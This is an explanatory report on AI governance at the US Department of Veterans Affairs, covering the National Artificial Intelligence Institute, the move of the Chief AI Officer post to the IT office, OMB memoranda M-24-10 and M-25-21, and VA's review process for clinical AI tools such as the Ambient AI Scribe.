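# The VA National Artificial Intelligence Institute, the Chief AI Officer and the governance of AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs

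## The institute and how the Chief AI Officer post moved to the IT office

The National Artificial Intelligence Institute (NAII) is a small office of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) that promotes the use of artificial intelligence in veterans' health care and helps to oversee it. It is now part of the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs VA's hospitals and clinics. VA's Chief AI Officer (CAIO), who coordinates the department's use of AI and manages its risks, is in the Office of Information and Technology (OIT), which is responsible for the whole department's computer systems. In July 2023, however, NAII's director, Gil Alterovitz, appeared in public as VA's Chief AI Officer. By January 2024, the department's Chief Technology Officer, Charles Worthington, held the title.

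VHA is so large that a decision to adopt an AI tool nationally affects many people. In slides from July 2023, Alterovitz (2023) listed 9.1 million patients, 120,000 clinicians and more than 1,200 medical facilities. He also listed 10 billion medical images and 800,000 genomic donations, which make VA attractive to people who build and study AI.

### Founding and purpose

VA created NAII in November 2019 as a joint initiative of its Office of Research and Development and the Center for Strategic Partnerships, which is part of the Secretary's office. In its announcement, VA named Alterovitz as director and emphasized research and development, along with large projects and national strategy. By 2022, the Office of Research and Development's web page *National Artificial Intelligence Institute (NAII)* described the institute more broadly, as the department's leading body for AI research, implementation,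 policy and collaboration. Neither description included a power to approve or forbid AI tools.

The institute has a narrower reach than its name suggests. At a House hearing on January 29, 2024, Representative Keith Self of Texas asked whether it was the institute with jurisdiction over AI development nationwide. Alterovitz replied that it was "the one within the VA" and that other agencies had their own institutes or centers, according to the hearing transcript, *The Future of Data Privacy and Artificial Intelligence at VA* (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2025).

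At the same hearing, Alterovitz said NAII took part in 15 to 20 projects, perhaps three of which were in use across VA's network. A few had come out of AI Tech Sprints, competitions in which outside teams build a tool for a problem VA has set and have something to show within 90 days. The sprint then under way was about clinicians' paperwork. One track was for software that turns a conversation between doctor and patient into a medical note, and the other was for software that pulls the important facts out of records from outside providers.

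Worthington (2024), in *Statement of Charles Worthington*, credited Alterovitz and his VHA colleagues with pioneering the NAII AI Network, a group of centers in Washington, DC, Long Beach, Kansas City and Tampa. Data scientists and clinicians there worked to bring AI research into hospital operations and tested quality-control systems for AI.

Some of NAII's pilots were experiments in local oversight. Alterovitz (2024), in *AI in Health Care at the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs (VA)*, described three of them:

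- a set of AI questions for the boards that protect human subjects in research;
- "model cards", which explain to patients and staff how a tool uses AI;
- AI oversight committees at medical centers, which checked AI that came in through purchasing or local quality-improvement work against the executive orders in force.

In January 2024, the oversight committees were running at four medical centers, a small trial in a system with more than 1,200 facilities.

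### Strategy, steering group and framework

VA's first AI strategy, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* of July 2021, set four goals: to use existing AI to improve veterans' outcomes and experiences, to increase the department's own AI capacity, to increase trust among veterans and other stakeholders, and to build on partnerships with other agencies and industry. Under these goals, VA committed to keep an inventory of its AI applications, set benchmarks for judging them, develop a procedure for certifying AI as trustworthy, and continue monitoring tools in use for poor performance and bias. VA put the strategy into effect in late September 2021. In the department's press release on the strategy, Alterovitz promised training for leaders, practitioners and users.

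VA's accounts differ on who wrote the strategy. The department credited a VA-wide AI Task Force in the document itself, while the VA Office of Research and Development wrote that NAII had led the work and coordinated more than 20 VA offices. Both can be true if NAII's staff led the task force, but the claim that NAII led the work comes from one of its parent offices.

The implementation plan made an AI Executive Steering Group, not NAII, responsible for executing the strategy. The Data Governance Council, VA's department-wide body for decisions about data, would set up the group in consultation with the task force. NAII still treated execution as part of its work. In a talk introducing the institute in July 2023, Alterovitz listed the strategy's four execution priorities (a community of practitioners, investment in research, fewer barriers between research and use, and a model for measuring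 VA's maturity in AI) and added a fifth, supplying expertise in AI research, implementation and policy.

By January 2024 the central arrangement had changed somewhat. Matthew Rosendale, who chaired the hearing, asked who made the final decision about an AI use case, meaning a particular application of AI. Worthington answered that use cases had gone up to the Data Governance Council, which could assess the work of NAII's staff. So NAII's staff did the analysis, but they did not control the council above them. Alterovitz added that an AI Working Group operated at headquarters as part of the same data governance structure.

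NAII's influence is clearest in the Trustworthy AI Framework, which VA adopted in July 2023. Under its six principles, an AI system at VA should have a clear purpose, be effective and safe, keep data secure and private, treat people fairly, be transparent and explainable, and have someone who monitors it and is accountable for it.

The drafters mainly merged existing rules, drawing on Executive Order 13960 on trustworthy AI in government, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, two executive orders on racial equity and VA's own data ethics framework. MeriTalk reported in *VA Launches New Trustworthy AI Framework* that VA was the first federal agency to combine all of the White House's AI work in a single public framework. Secretary Denis McDonough publicly announced the framework about two months after its adoption. Edwards (2023) reported the announcement on September 11 in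 *Denis McDonough*.

Alterovitz titled his slide on the subject "VA NAII Trustworthy AI Framework", and Worthington told Congress that the institute had launched it under Alterovitz's leadership. NAII's staff used the framework to assess use cases, going through a series of questions about each one and classing it as consistent or inconsistent with the principles. If a project fell short, Alterovitz said, there was time to draw up a "consistency plan" and return to the questions until more of them had answers.

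NAII and OIT were already writing policy together at this point. In the same month, July 2023, NAII and the office of the Chief Technology Officer issued a joint bulletin on generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. They warned that the technology brought new risks to veterans' privacy and safety. *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from VA's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, refers back to this warning.

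### How the title changed hands

On the slides dated July 20, 2023, Alterovitz gave his titles as director of NAII and Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer, VA. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy use of AI, which for the first time required all federal agencies to designate a chief AI officer, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Taps CTO Charles Worthington With Dual AI Chief Role*. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind federal agencies, described the officer's duties as coordinating an agency's use of AI, promoting innovation and managing the risks.

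The hearing of January 29, 2024 is the earliest of these occasions on which Worthington had the title. The printed witness list identifies him only as Chief Technology Officer, but Rosendale introduced him as also serving as chief AI officer. In his opening statement, Worthington described himself as the agency's Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer in OIT and introduced Alterovitz as director of the institute and "VHA's Chief AI Officer".

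On February 15, Worthington gave the same two titles in writing to the House Subcommittee on Health. GovCIO Media & Research described that appearance as the first public mention of his new role, but the January transcript shows that he had used the title in public 17 days earlier. In April, Alterovitz signed his slides as Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer of VHA and did not use the department-wide title.

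The department-wide title therefore passed from NAII's director to the Chief Technology Officer between July 20, 2023 and January 29, 2024. The executive order was issued in that interval, and GovCIO Media & Research grouped the appointment with those that other agencies made after the order. But an order to name a CAIO does not explain why VA, which already had an official using that title, chose a different official. VA had not answered the outlet's request for comment on the change, and no one at the January hearing asked about it or gave a reason.

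Alterovitz kept the title of chief AI officer, but only for VA's health arm, so for a while VA had two chief AI officers. The new federal duties attached to the department-wide post, which NAII's director no longer held. Worthington told the January hearing that OMB's guidance called for an AI governance committee under himself and the Deputy Secretary. That committee became VA's AI Governance Council.

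OMB issued its final rules as memorandum M-24-10 on March 28, 2024. It told agencies how to govern their use of AI and required extra safeguards for uses labeled "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, which has a single category, "high-impact" AI, in place of the earlier two, as the VA Office of Inspector General noted in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

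NAII's framework remained part of VA's AI guidance after the Chief AI Officer title moved to the IT office. In its compliance plan for M-24-10, the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) listed the framework's six principles among its existing AI guidance, all of which it had reviewed for consistency with the memorandum.

### NAII inside the Digital Health Office

Evan Carey became NAII's acting director in 2024, sometime after Alterovitz's April presentation. According to the biography that VA supplied to Congress, he had been the institute's deputy director for the AI Network and its chief data scientist, and before that a health data researcher at VA. The biography does not list him as chief AI officer of either VHA or the department. When Carey accompanied Worthington to a hearing on September 15, 2025, the witness list of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) identified him only as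 acting director of NAII.

The same list placed NAII in the Digital Health Office, a new unit of the Veterans Health Administration (VHA). The office sets VHA's digital health strategy, and its portfolio includes AI, telehealth, mobile apps, wearable devices and health data. In *VA's Digital Health Office*, VHA said that an acting chief, Nadia Smith, was still establishing the office at the Under Secretary's direction. NAII had begun under two parent offices, one in research and the other in the Secretary's office, but by September 2025 it was a unit within VHA's digital operations.

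NAII also had only three staff, according to people interviewed in late 2025 by inspectors reviewing VA's use of generative AI. The VA Office of Inspector General published that figure in January 2026. The inspectors did not say whether it included people at the network's field sites, so it may understate the number who did some work for the institute. Their final report described both NAII and the CAIO's group as small teams. The CAIO's team, however, is part of the office of the Chief Technology Officer, which Worthington said had more than 100 engineers, designers, architects and product managers.

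The institute also came to describe itself more modestly. In 2023 its mission was to make VA the preeminent organization for AI research, development and training, "with impact on a global scale". By January 2026 its web page, as quoted by the VA Office of Inspector General, referred to delivering "safe, effective, and trustworthy solutions".

The department-wide Chief AI Officer post was in OIT, while the clinical specialists were in VHA. The inspectors found that through 2025 the two teams coordinated VA's AI efforts for health care without a formalized governance relationship. VHA's IT committee formally linked them in January 2026 by announcing an AI in Healthcare Workgroup, which NAII and the Chief AI Office chair jointly.

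### The current holders

Worthington announced on March 12, 2026 that he was leaving VA, and the department split his two jobs between two people. MeriTalk (2026) reported that from March 16, George Waddington would be acting Chief Technology Officer and Kimberly McManus would be acting Chief AI Officer and deputy CTO. McManus had joined Worthington's team as deputy CTO for data in April 2023 and was its deputy CTO for AI when he left. The CAIO post stayed in the technology office, since McManus is also a deputy there.

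McManus was still acting Chief AI Officer on September 2, 2026, when she spoke at an industry event about VA's plans for new general-purpose AI tools and more staff training, according to MeriTalk. Carey was acting director of NAII in September 2025. The inspectors still referred to an acting director in January 2026 but did not name the person.

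## Setting AI policy and settling who decides

VA designed its arrangements for deciding AI policy around OMB's rules of March 2024, which OMB replaced a year later.

### What OMB asked of agencies

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), known as M-24-10, gave agencies 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer, who would carry out the memorandum on behalf of the agency's head. An agency that already had one had to consider whether to give that person more authority or appoint someone else. The officer could hold another job, such as Chief Technology Officer, but needed significant expertise in AI and enough rank to deal regularly with the Deputy Secretary. The memorandum listed 21 duties for the officer, including advising the agency's leaders, writing its AI strategy and compliance plan, keeping its inventory of AI uses,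 and setting up controls to prevent the agency from using AI that broke the rules.

Large agencies also needed an AI governance board, chaired by the Deputy Secretary with the CAIO as vice-chair. Young wrote that agencies should not assign these roles to anyone else. The full board had to meet at least twice a year, and its members had to include senior officials for IT, privacy, law, budget, civil rights, equity and several other fields.

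*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, kept the CAIO and the board, with the same chair and vice-chair. It dropped the minimum of two meetings a year and the instruction not to assign the two roles to others. It also removed equity from the list of required fields and made procurement, human capital and customer experience mandatory only when relevant, while privacy, law and civil rights stayed compulsory.

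The larger change was in who may accept risk. Vought told agency heads to let "trained and accountable" officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risks of an AI use case, and encouraged them to pick officials who answer for the results of the work. Under M-24-10, only the CAIO could decide that a use on OMB's list of presumptively risky purposes did not need the extra safeguards. Under M-25-21, another official can decide this and notify the CAIO in writing, and the CAIO may overrule the decision. The power to waive a safeguard remains with the CAIO, who may not delegate it.

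VA divides responsibility for AI. Staff in the Veterans Health Administration answer for the results of a clinical tool, while the Chief AI Officer, in the Office of Information and Technology, is responsible for waivers and the AI inventory.

Charles Worthington, then the CAIO, took the new memorandum mainly as a reason to move faster. In an email that the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) released, he told colleagues that his office would help the owners of use cases meet the "new streamlined requirements" and look for ways to speed up the most promising uses. One VA AI leader later told the VA Office of Inspector General (OIG) that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That is close to OMB's wording, although OMB also required officials at that level to be trained and accountable.

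### VA's AI Governance Council

In its September 2024 compliance plan, which Worthington prepared, the Department of Veterans Affairs described its AI Governance Council as the principal body for overseeing the safety, privacy and security of AI. The Deputy Secretary chairs the Council, and the CAIO and VHA's Chief Digital Health Officer are co-vice-chairs. OMB had asked for only the CAIO to be vice-chair. VA added the Chief Digital Health Officer, which gave VHA a higher standing on the Council than the benefits and cemetery administrations, which are also members.

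Under the plan, the Council included fifteen organizations within VA, including the OIG, whose inspectors later reviewed how VA governed its AI. Young had suggested that agencies consider including their inspectors general.

The Council approves the department's AI strategy, and it creates and approves policies for checking AI against federal standards. It can take part in testing a system before it goes into use, and it reviews evaluations afterwards. Each year it gives final approval to the inventory and to VA reviewers' decisions about individual use cases.

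The AI Operations Directorate, a group under the CAIO, does the daily work of carrying out OMB's requirements and helping put AI into use across VA. If the Directorate and a program office disagree about developing, buying, testing or using an AI system, the Council settles the dispute. This puts the CAIO in an awkward position, as head of one side and co-vice-chair of the Council. The Chief Digital Health Officer is a counterweight when the program office belongs to VHA, but a benefits office has no equivalent official and depends more on the Deputy Secretary.

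NAII's director has no named seat on the Council, although the plan lists more than a dozen officials who represent particular fields, from the Chief Risk Officer to the director of the Center for Women Veterans. NAII is in the AI and Emerging Technology section of VHA's Digital Health Office, so it normally reaches the Council through the Chief Digital Health Officer. VHA could presumably choose to bring NAII's director as one of its representatives.

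It is less clear who formally held the CAIO post in 2024. *Active VA Designations of Authority*, a list of powers assigned by VA's leaders, has an entry from the Secretary naming the Chief Information Officer as CAIO. The entry is dated March 28, 2024, the day OMB issued M-24-10. But Worthington, the Chief Technology Officer, was already using the title and still used it in the September plan. The Chief Information Officer may have passed the work to him, since both jobs are in OIT, but the list has no entry for this.

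The table shows who does what, mainly under the 2024 plan.

| Job | Who decides or leads | NAII's part |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The Council approves it; the CAIO prepares it and carries it out | No named seat on the Council |
| Guidance | The CAIO's office, with NAII on health care | Joint issuer of the 2023 bulletin on generative AI |
| Training | The CAIO's team and NAII both train reviewers of use cases | Develops an introductory AI course with VHA's training staff |
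| Clinical expertise | NAII, within VHA | Designs a system of regional reviewers |
| Research | Research review boards protect the people studied | Supports research but does not replace the boards |
| Final approval | The Council, for the inventory and review decisions; the CAIO, for waivers | No approval power of its own |

Most AI research is outside OMB's rules, and a review board's approval is the main check on it. But when a study uses AI on current patients in a way that affects their care, the researchers may have to meet OMB's requirements for the AI as well as get the board's approval.

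NAII's most distinctive job in the plan was to develop what VA called a "distributed governance model" for VHA. Representatives of the Veterans Integrated Service Networks (VISNs), VHA's regional groups of hospitals and clinics, would help review AI used in their own regions. Several networks had already set up AI oversight subcommittees or were doing so. Through this model, NAII could shape how hundreds of facilities handled AI, although the Council had final authority.

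### A shared policy: the 2023 bulletin on generative AI

The joint bulletin of July 2023 predates all the OMB rules described above. Much of the groundwork for it came from VA's technology offices. Kimberly McManus, now acting CAIO, and Varoon Mathur wrote a position paper on large language models for the Chief Technology Officer's office in May 2023. The VA Office of Inspector General traces the bulletin's call for "clear guidance and guardrails" to that paper, and its citation of the bulletin names only OIT.

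VA's guidance mostly applied existing rules on data. As VA summarized it in 2024, staff could not enter patient records or other sensitive data into public chat services such as ChatGPT, because VA loses control of whatever they type there. Staff also had to check the output for accuracy and remained responsible for their work. VA blocked most commercial chat sites and began testing a chat tool on its own network.

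This division of work suited a ban on risky websites, which is largely a question of data security. It worked less well once VA had approved its own chat tools and clinicians could enter patient information into them, because the open questions were then about medicine, such as which clinical tasks the tools were good enough for.

Vought asked agencies to develop a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI within 270 days, or by the end of December 2025. In June 2026 the OIG still cited the 2023 bulletin as VA's guidance. It also cited a draft document from VHA's Digital Health Office on using VA GPT, the department's chat tool, in clinical settings.

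### Two hubs, and a council "or similar mechanism"

VA published its next AI strategy, *Building the Future*, by early October 2025. It describes a "hub-and-spoke model" in which the hubs are the CAIO's team in OIT and NAII in VHA, and the spokes are people with AI knowledge in the regional networks and program offices.

VA described the model as "for AI expertise and upskilling" and put it in the chapter on the workforce, not the one on governance. That is narrower than the account in ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, which reported that the hubs would set "strategy, standards and governance". Nothing in VA's description makes NAII an equal partner in setting policy. VA also planned to recruit at least ten experts to the CAIO's team, whose work would include developing AI standards, but set no such target for NAII, which had three staff.

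In the chapter on governance, VA said that an "AI executive group" was coordinating work across the department. It listed formalizing collaboration "through an AI governance council or similar mechanism" among the steps still to take. This wording is odd, because a year earlier VA had described a working Council with a chair, members and powers. Vought had also given large agencies until early July 2025 to convene their boards.

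The executive group may have been the Council under a new name, or a smaller group that took over the Council's work after it stopped meeting. VA may also have meant only that it would update the Council's charter. The strategy is consistent with all three readings, but it is hard to reconcile with a Council that was still working exactly as VA had described it in 2024. The OIG's later account of who oversees AI for health care lists NAII, the CAIO's team and a VHA committee, but not the Council.

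VA later produced a compliance plan for M-25-21. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to government, lists it among agency documents under the date January 7, 2026. If that is the plan's date, VA was about three months late. The listing does not describe the Council, so it is unconfirmed whether the Deputy Secretary still chairs it in the form VA set out in 2024.

VA medical centers may try approved AI tools when headquarters cannot yet provide something similar, as long as they register the pilot centrally and report the results. VA also promised to establish AI governance in the regional networks throughout VHA to manage high-impact uses in health care. This continued the model NAII was developing in 2024.

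### What the inspectors found in 2025

The OIG began its review on October 14, 2025, within weeks of the new strategy. Inspectors found an informal but active relationship between NAII and the CAIO's team. No charter or agreement specified which decisions each team was responsible for. Both teams gave presentations, wrote tip sheets and ran online forums where staff asked questions and shared instructions for the chat tools. In the 90 days to January 6, 2026, the CAIO's forum had 10,997 active users and NAII's had 4,835.

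The inspectors also found that VHA's program offices and field staff could develop or acquire AI without formal approval from NAII or the CAIO's team, though they might consult either. A month before the review, Worthington had told Congress that VA thoroughly reviewed each AI use case at the agency level, according to the transcript of the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs hearing *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Both statements can be true if staff can start a project without approval and the agency reviews the tool later, before it goes into operation. By then a hospital may already have spent money on the tool, and its staff may want to keep it.

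At the same hearing, Representative Nikki Budzinski of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said she was worried about a lack of governance structures and about AI projects developing in silos. The OIG's finding partly supports her concerns. The hubs were in regular contact, so they were not strictly silos, but their cooperation depended on who held the jobs, and Worthington left within six months of the hearing.

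### VHA's committees of 2026

NAII and the CAIO's office jointly chair the AI in Healthcare Workgroup, which is under VHA's IT Committee. In its reply to the VA Office of Inspector General, VHA assigned the Workgroup to write rules for using general-purpose AI tools in clinical work.

The AI Assessment Subcommittee is a separate body with its own charter, also under the IT Committee. It and the AI leads in the regional networks are to help the Workgroup write the rules. The subcommittee is the formal channel between NAII and the National Center for Patient Safety, which gained a seat on the subcommittee after the inspectors raised their concerns.

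The IT Committee only makes recommendations, which go to VHA's Healthcare Operations Council and Governance Board. It also passes the Workgroup's progress reports to the Under Secretary for Health, who runs VHA. NAII gains from this arrangement because it now has a chair's role in writing clinical AI policy, which it never had on the department's Council. The CAIO's office has an equal role, but in a committee that answers to VHA's leadership.

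### Control from OIT or from VHA

The first argument for central control is enforcement. According to the 2024 plan, VA can shut down an AI system that breaks the rules by denying it authority to operate, the security approval every system needs, or by blocking its connection to VA's network. These are IT powers, and NAII has no similar ones. A single office can also keep one inventory and apply the same privacy rules everywhere. VA uses AI to process disability claims and plans to use it in burial scheduling and call centers, where a health office has no special knowledge. OMB holds the CAIO, not NAII, accountable for the whole department.

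But most of VA's AI is in health care. Worthington told the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs that 82 percent of the department's use cases came from VHA. Carol Harris of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified that 72 percent of VHA's use cases were high-impact, compared with 64 percent for VA as a whole. A reviewer needs clinical knowledge to judge whether a mistake in a draft medical note could harm a patient, and engineers can easily miss the danger. OMB's preference for officials who answer for results also favors VHA here.

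Both offices have weaknesses as overseers. NAII is tiny, and it exists partly to promote the tools it would have to judge. The CAIO's office has a similar conflict, because OIT runs VA GPT. OIT was also under strain in 2025. Budzinski said that OIT planned to cut at least 20 percent of its workforce and that VA had no confirmed Chief Information Officer.

The evidence favors dividing the decision by subject. OIT is better placed to decide whether a tool is secure enough for VA's network, and VHA to decide whether it is safe for a given clinical use. General-purpose chat tools are harder to assign to one office, because OIT supplied them as office software and clinicians then used them for patient notes. The joint Workgroup is a reasonable place to handle these tools, because both offices have to sign the rules.

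The arrangement is weakest when the two chairs disagree. A dispute in the Workgroup would presumably go up through the IT Committee to VHA's leaders. Under the 2024 plan, a dispute between a program office and the CAIO's staff goes to the Council, under the Deputy Secretary. VHA has not explained how its new committees relate to the Council, so each office could appeal to whichever body it expects to be more favorable.

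## Reviewing a clinical AI tool before it is used

A clinical AI tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) needs the same security approval as any other computer system and must also pass a separate AI review. VA set out this review in its September 2024 compliance plan for M-24-10.

### The three steps

The review begins when the use case owner, the office or employee responsible for the tool, submits a short intake form. Reviewers use the form to decide whether OMB's rules apply. If the tool does not meet OMB's definition of AI, or is research that the rules exempt, the review ends.

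If the rules apply, the owner fills in a longer questionnaire that OMB requires. Reviewers use the answers to decide whether the use could affect people's safety or rights. If they decide it could not, it needs no further review.

If a use affects safety or rights, the owner then answers questions about safeguards, and reviewers decide whether the tool meets OMB's requirements. A new tool must meet them before it goes into operation, unless VA grants an extension or a waiver.

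The reviewers come from the CAIO's team and from VA's administrations and offices, which appoint their own. VA wanted them to judge each system as a whole and compare it with doing the same work without AI. In September 2024, VA was still writing their scoring guide and expected them to spend the first year mostly reading the evidence by hand. They had a reference list of typical VA uses, explaining why VA classed each one as it did. After the reviews, each administration certifies that its part of the inventory is complete and correct, and the AI Governance Council gives final approval.

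This process depends on the owners of AI tools submitting a form. VA sent a memorandum to the whole department and contacted the owners of AI uses listed in its 2022 and 2023 inventories. It had also begun adding AI checks to its existing reviews of system security, IT purchases and software requests, to find tools whose owners had not submitted a form.

### Why most research is exempt

OMB's rules cover AI that an agency uses in its work. A study that tests a model on old scans doesn't affect patients' care, so it is exempt.

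VA applies both the research rules and OMB's rules to prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time, if they have "real world impact". For example, doctors might see the model's output during treatment and act on it. A prospective study that hides the output from the patients' doctors would presumably stay exempt from OMB's rules.

In M-25-21, Vought exempted basic and applied research from the rules unless researchers are doing it to develop a particular AI application for the agency. Under that wording, a VA team building an AI tool to read scans in VA hospitals could come under the rules before any patient is involved.

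### Which uses need safeguards

OMB's M-24-10 had two categories for risky uses of AI, and a use could fall into both. Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) summarizes the definitions. AI was rights-impacting if its output affected a decision about a particular person or organization, and that decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on matters such as civil rights, privacy or equal access to services. It was safety-impacting if its output could affect people's well-being or the safety of the environment, property or critical infrastructure.

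M-25-21 replaced these with high-impact AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights, access to services, health, safety or certain other interests. In health care, Vought told agencies to presume that AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment, or performs a medically relevant function of a medical device. VA's REACH VET model fits this description. It identifies the 0.1 percent of veterans at highest risk of suicide so that staff can contact them.

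A tool can be high-impact even if a person reviews everything it produces. But whether its output is a "principal basis" for a medical decision is a matter of judgment, because a tool can contribute to a decision without being a main reason for it.

Vought listed seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

- **Testing before deployment.** Tests should reflect expected real-world results. If a vendor will not share its code or model, the agency can query the tool and study its answers, or send the vendor test data and get the results back.
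- **An impact assessment.** The agency records the tool's purpose, expected benefit, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and schedules later reassessments.
- **Continued monitoring.** Staff check for harm, declining performance and changes in how people use the tool.
- **Training.** Operators learn to interpret the output of that particular tool and act on it.
- **Human oversight.** The agency makes people accountable for the tool and, where practicable, adds a fail-safe.
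- **Appeals.** Where appropriate, people affected by a decision can get a timely human review.
- **Feedback.** Users and, where appropriate, the public can comment on the tool.

The impact assessment also needs comments from an independent reviewer in the agency and the signature of the official who accepts the risk. The reviewer must not have helped develop the tool. NAII develops and pilots some tools itself, so its staff could not review those.

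In an email that the Department of Veterans Affairs released, Worthington told colleagues that the new rules, M-25-21, kept "many of the same requirements" in a slimmed-down form. His office continued to hold weekly sessions where use case owners could ask for help.

### Deadlines, waivers and shutdown

Under M-24-10, tools already in use had until December 1, 2024 to meet the requirements. If a tool could not meet them by then, VA could ask OMB by October 15 for a one-year extension, grant a waiver, or stop using the tool until it complied.

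OMB lets an agency waive a requirement only if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical agency operations. At VA, the owner has to explain in writing why the tool cannot meet the requirement. The CAIO's office keeps a central record of waivers and reviews them at least once a year. VA had issued no waivers by September 2024.

M-25-21 kept the two grounds for a waiver. Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver or state that they have none. VA's inspector general reports on its own AI separately, and its *Artificial Intelligence Reporting* states that the office had no waivers as of November 2025.

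When VA finds that a tool breaks the rules, it first works with the tool's owner to fix the problem. If that fails, VA weighs the tool's benefits against the risks of keeping it. VA can then shut the tool down through OIT's security and network controls.

M-25-21 gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to document the minimum practices for their high-impact AI. It does not provide for extensions like those of 2024. An agency must stop using a tool that does not comply, although it can exempt a small, temporary pilot if the CAIO certifies the pilot. Where possible, people in the pilot must be able to opt out.

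Little public evidence shows how well VA met this deadline. In June 2026, VA's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, told Military Times that VA discontinues "any use case that cannot be brought into compliance". Slaven also said that every high-impact system must have an impact assessment and a risk mitigation plan before use. These statements describe VA's policy and do not show how many tools complied by April 3.

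VA's 2025 inventory records whether each deployed high-impact tool has had testing, an impact assessment and an independent review. But VA published the inventory in late January 2026, more than two months before the deadline. Officials at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told Military Times that their approach to AI oversight was "Show me, don't just tell me."

### A worked example: Ambient AI Scribe

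Ambient AI Scribe listens to a conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a note for the medical record. At the first step of the review, OMB's rules clearly applied to it because it is generative AI that VA wanted to use in everyday care.

At the second step, in 2024, VA classed the tool as both rights-impacting and safety-impacting. It processes private conversations, which bears on rights, and a wrong dose in a note could mislead the next clinician who reads it, which bears on safety. In 2025, VA classed it as high-impact under the new rules. This was the more cautious reading, since VA could have argued that a draft note is not a principal basis for treatment because a clinician checks it.

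These classifications meant that the scribe needed the full set of safeguards. The VA Office of Inspector General (OIG) reported that VA was applying them, including all seven minimum practices, while the tool was still in pilots. The OIG presented VA's handling of the scribe as a model for its general-purpose chat tools, which VA had not classed as high-impact. It did not report the scribe's test results, so its account is evidence that VA followed the process but not that the notes were accurate.

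VA is now expanding its use of the AI scribe beyond pilots. In September 2026, Robles (2026) reported in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* that VA was seeking a department-wide contract. Eight days later, Pennic (2026) reported in *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* that VA had selected Abridge to supply scribe software for both its older health record system and its replacement.

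Reviewers should assess the scribe again because of this expansion. M-25-21 requires agencies to reassess a tool after a significant modification, which includes a major change in its scope or setting. A product that worked well in a few clinics may make different mistakes in other specialties or with another record system.

VA is also preparing a similar tool. Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) describes a "clinical AI agent" for the new record system, which would reduce the time clinicians spend on documentation during visits. VA lists it as a use case of the office installing that system. Vought encouraged agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, so reviewers could reuse some of their work on the scribe.

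### How many tools need review

The published counts of VA's AI differ, mainly because they cover different things.

| Inventory | Total uses | In operation | Needing extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 127 | 40 | VA did not have to identify them |
| 2024 | 227, or 229 with the OIG's | 130 | 145 |
| 2025 | 367, including 72 retired | 138 | 215 |

For 2024, VA counted 227 uses. OMB's total of 229, which GAO also used, included two from the OIG.

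Sources differ more on how many AI uses VA had in 2023. Harris (2025), in *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges*, testified for GAO that VA had 40 uses in 2023 and 229 in 2024, a nearly sixfold increase. But Nextgov/FCW reported that VA's 2024 inventory had only 100 more uses than the previous one, which puts the 2023 total at about 127. In January 2024, Worthington had told Congress that 40 uses were in operation, so GAO probably compared the tools in operation in 2023 with the full list for 2024. Compared like for like, the full list grew by about 80 percent, and the number in operation rose from 40 to 130.

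VA's records were also unreliable. GAO reported in December 2023 that the inventory left out some required information and had errors in other entries. Harris testified that, as of September 2025, VA had still not carried out GAO's recommendation to correct this.

The percentages that Worthington and GAO gave the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs allow a rough estimate of the workload in health care. VHA had 82 percent of the 227 uses, or about 186, and 72 percent of those, or roughly 134, were high-impact. That fits with the total of 145 high-impact uses across VA, most of which were in VHA.

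Reviewing 134 clinical uses would mean about 45 for each of NAII's three staff. The 2024 timetable allowed at most three months between the plan and the December deadline. *Pioneering the Future* (Colón Vargas and Mathur, 2024), an account of the inventory by VA staff, acknowledged the tight timelines. The team dealt with high-impact uses first and relied on existing evaluations where it could.

This shortcut was reasonable for many of the tools. A VA spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that a large proportion of VA's uses were devices that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared. A hospital that buys one has evidence that it works for its intended purpose, but still has to train staff and monitor how the device performs with its own patients.

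The review load has grown since then. Oliverio (2026) reported in *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* that VA classed 215 of the 367 AI uses in its 2025 inventory (59 percent) as high-impact. The headline overstates how many were operating, since MeriTalk counted 138 deployed, 21 in pilots, 136 in development or acquisition, and 72 retired. Between 143 and 215 high-impact uses remain, depending on how many of the retired ones were high-impact.

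The number in operation rose by only eight between the two inventories, so most of the new work was still to come. Reviewers might have to decide whether to approve up to 157 pilots and unfinished projects for wider use.

### NAII's regional reviewers

NAII planned to spread this work through its distributed model, with representatives of the regional networks (VISNs) as reviewers. NAII and the CAIO's team would train the representatives, who would also help oversee the tools after review. The networks' AI oversight subcommittees were responsible for assessing whether local tools followed VA's Trustworthy AI Framework.

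Regional reviewers know their hospitals and can see how a tool fits into the work there. They may also be close to the people who want the tool. OMB's test of independence excludes only those who helped develop it, so a reviewer could work for the managers who decided to buy it. Central training and a shared scoring guide would help but would not remove the pressure to approve the tool.

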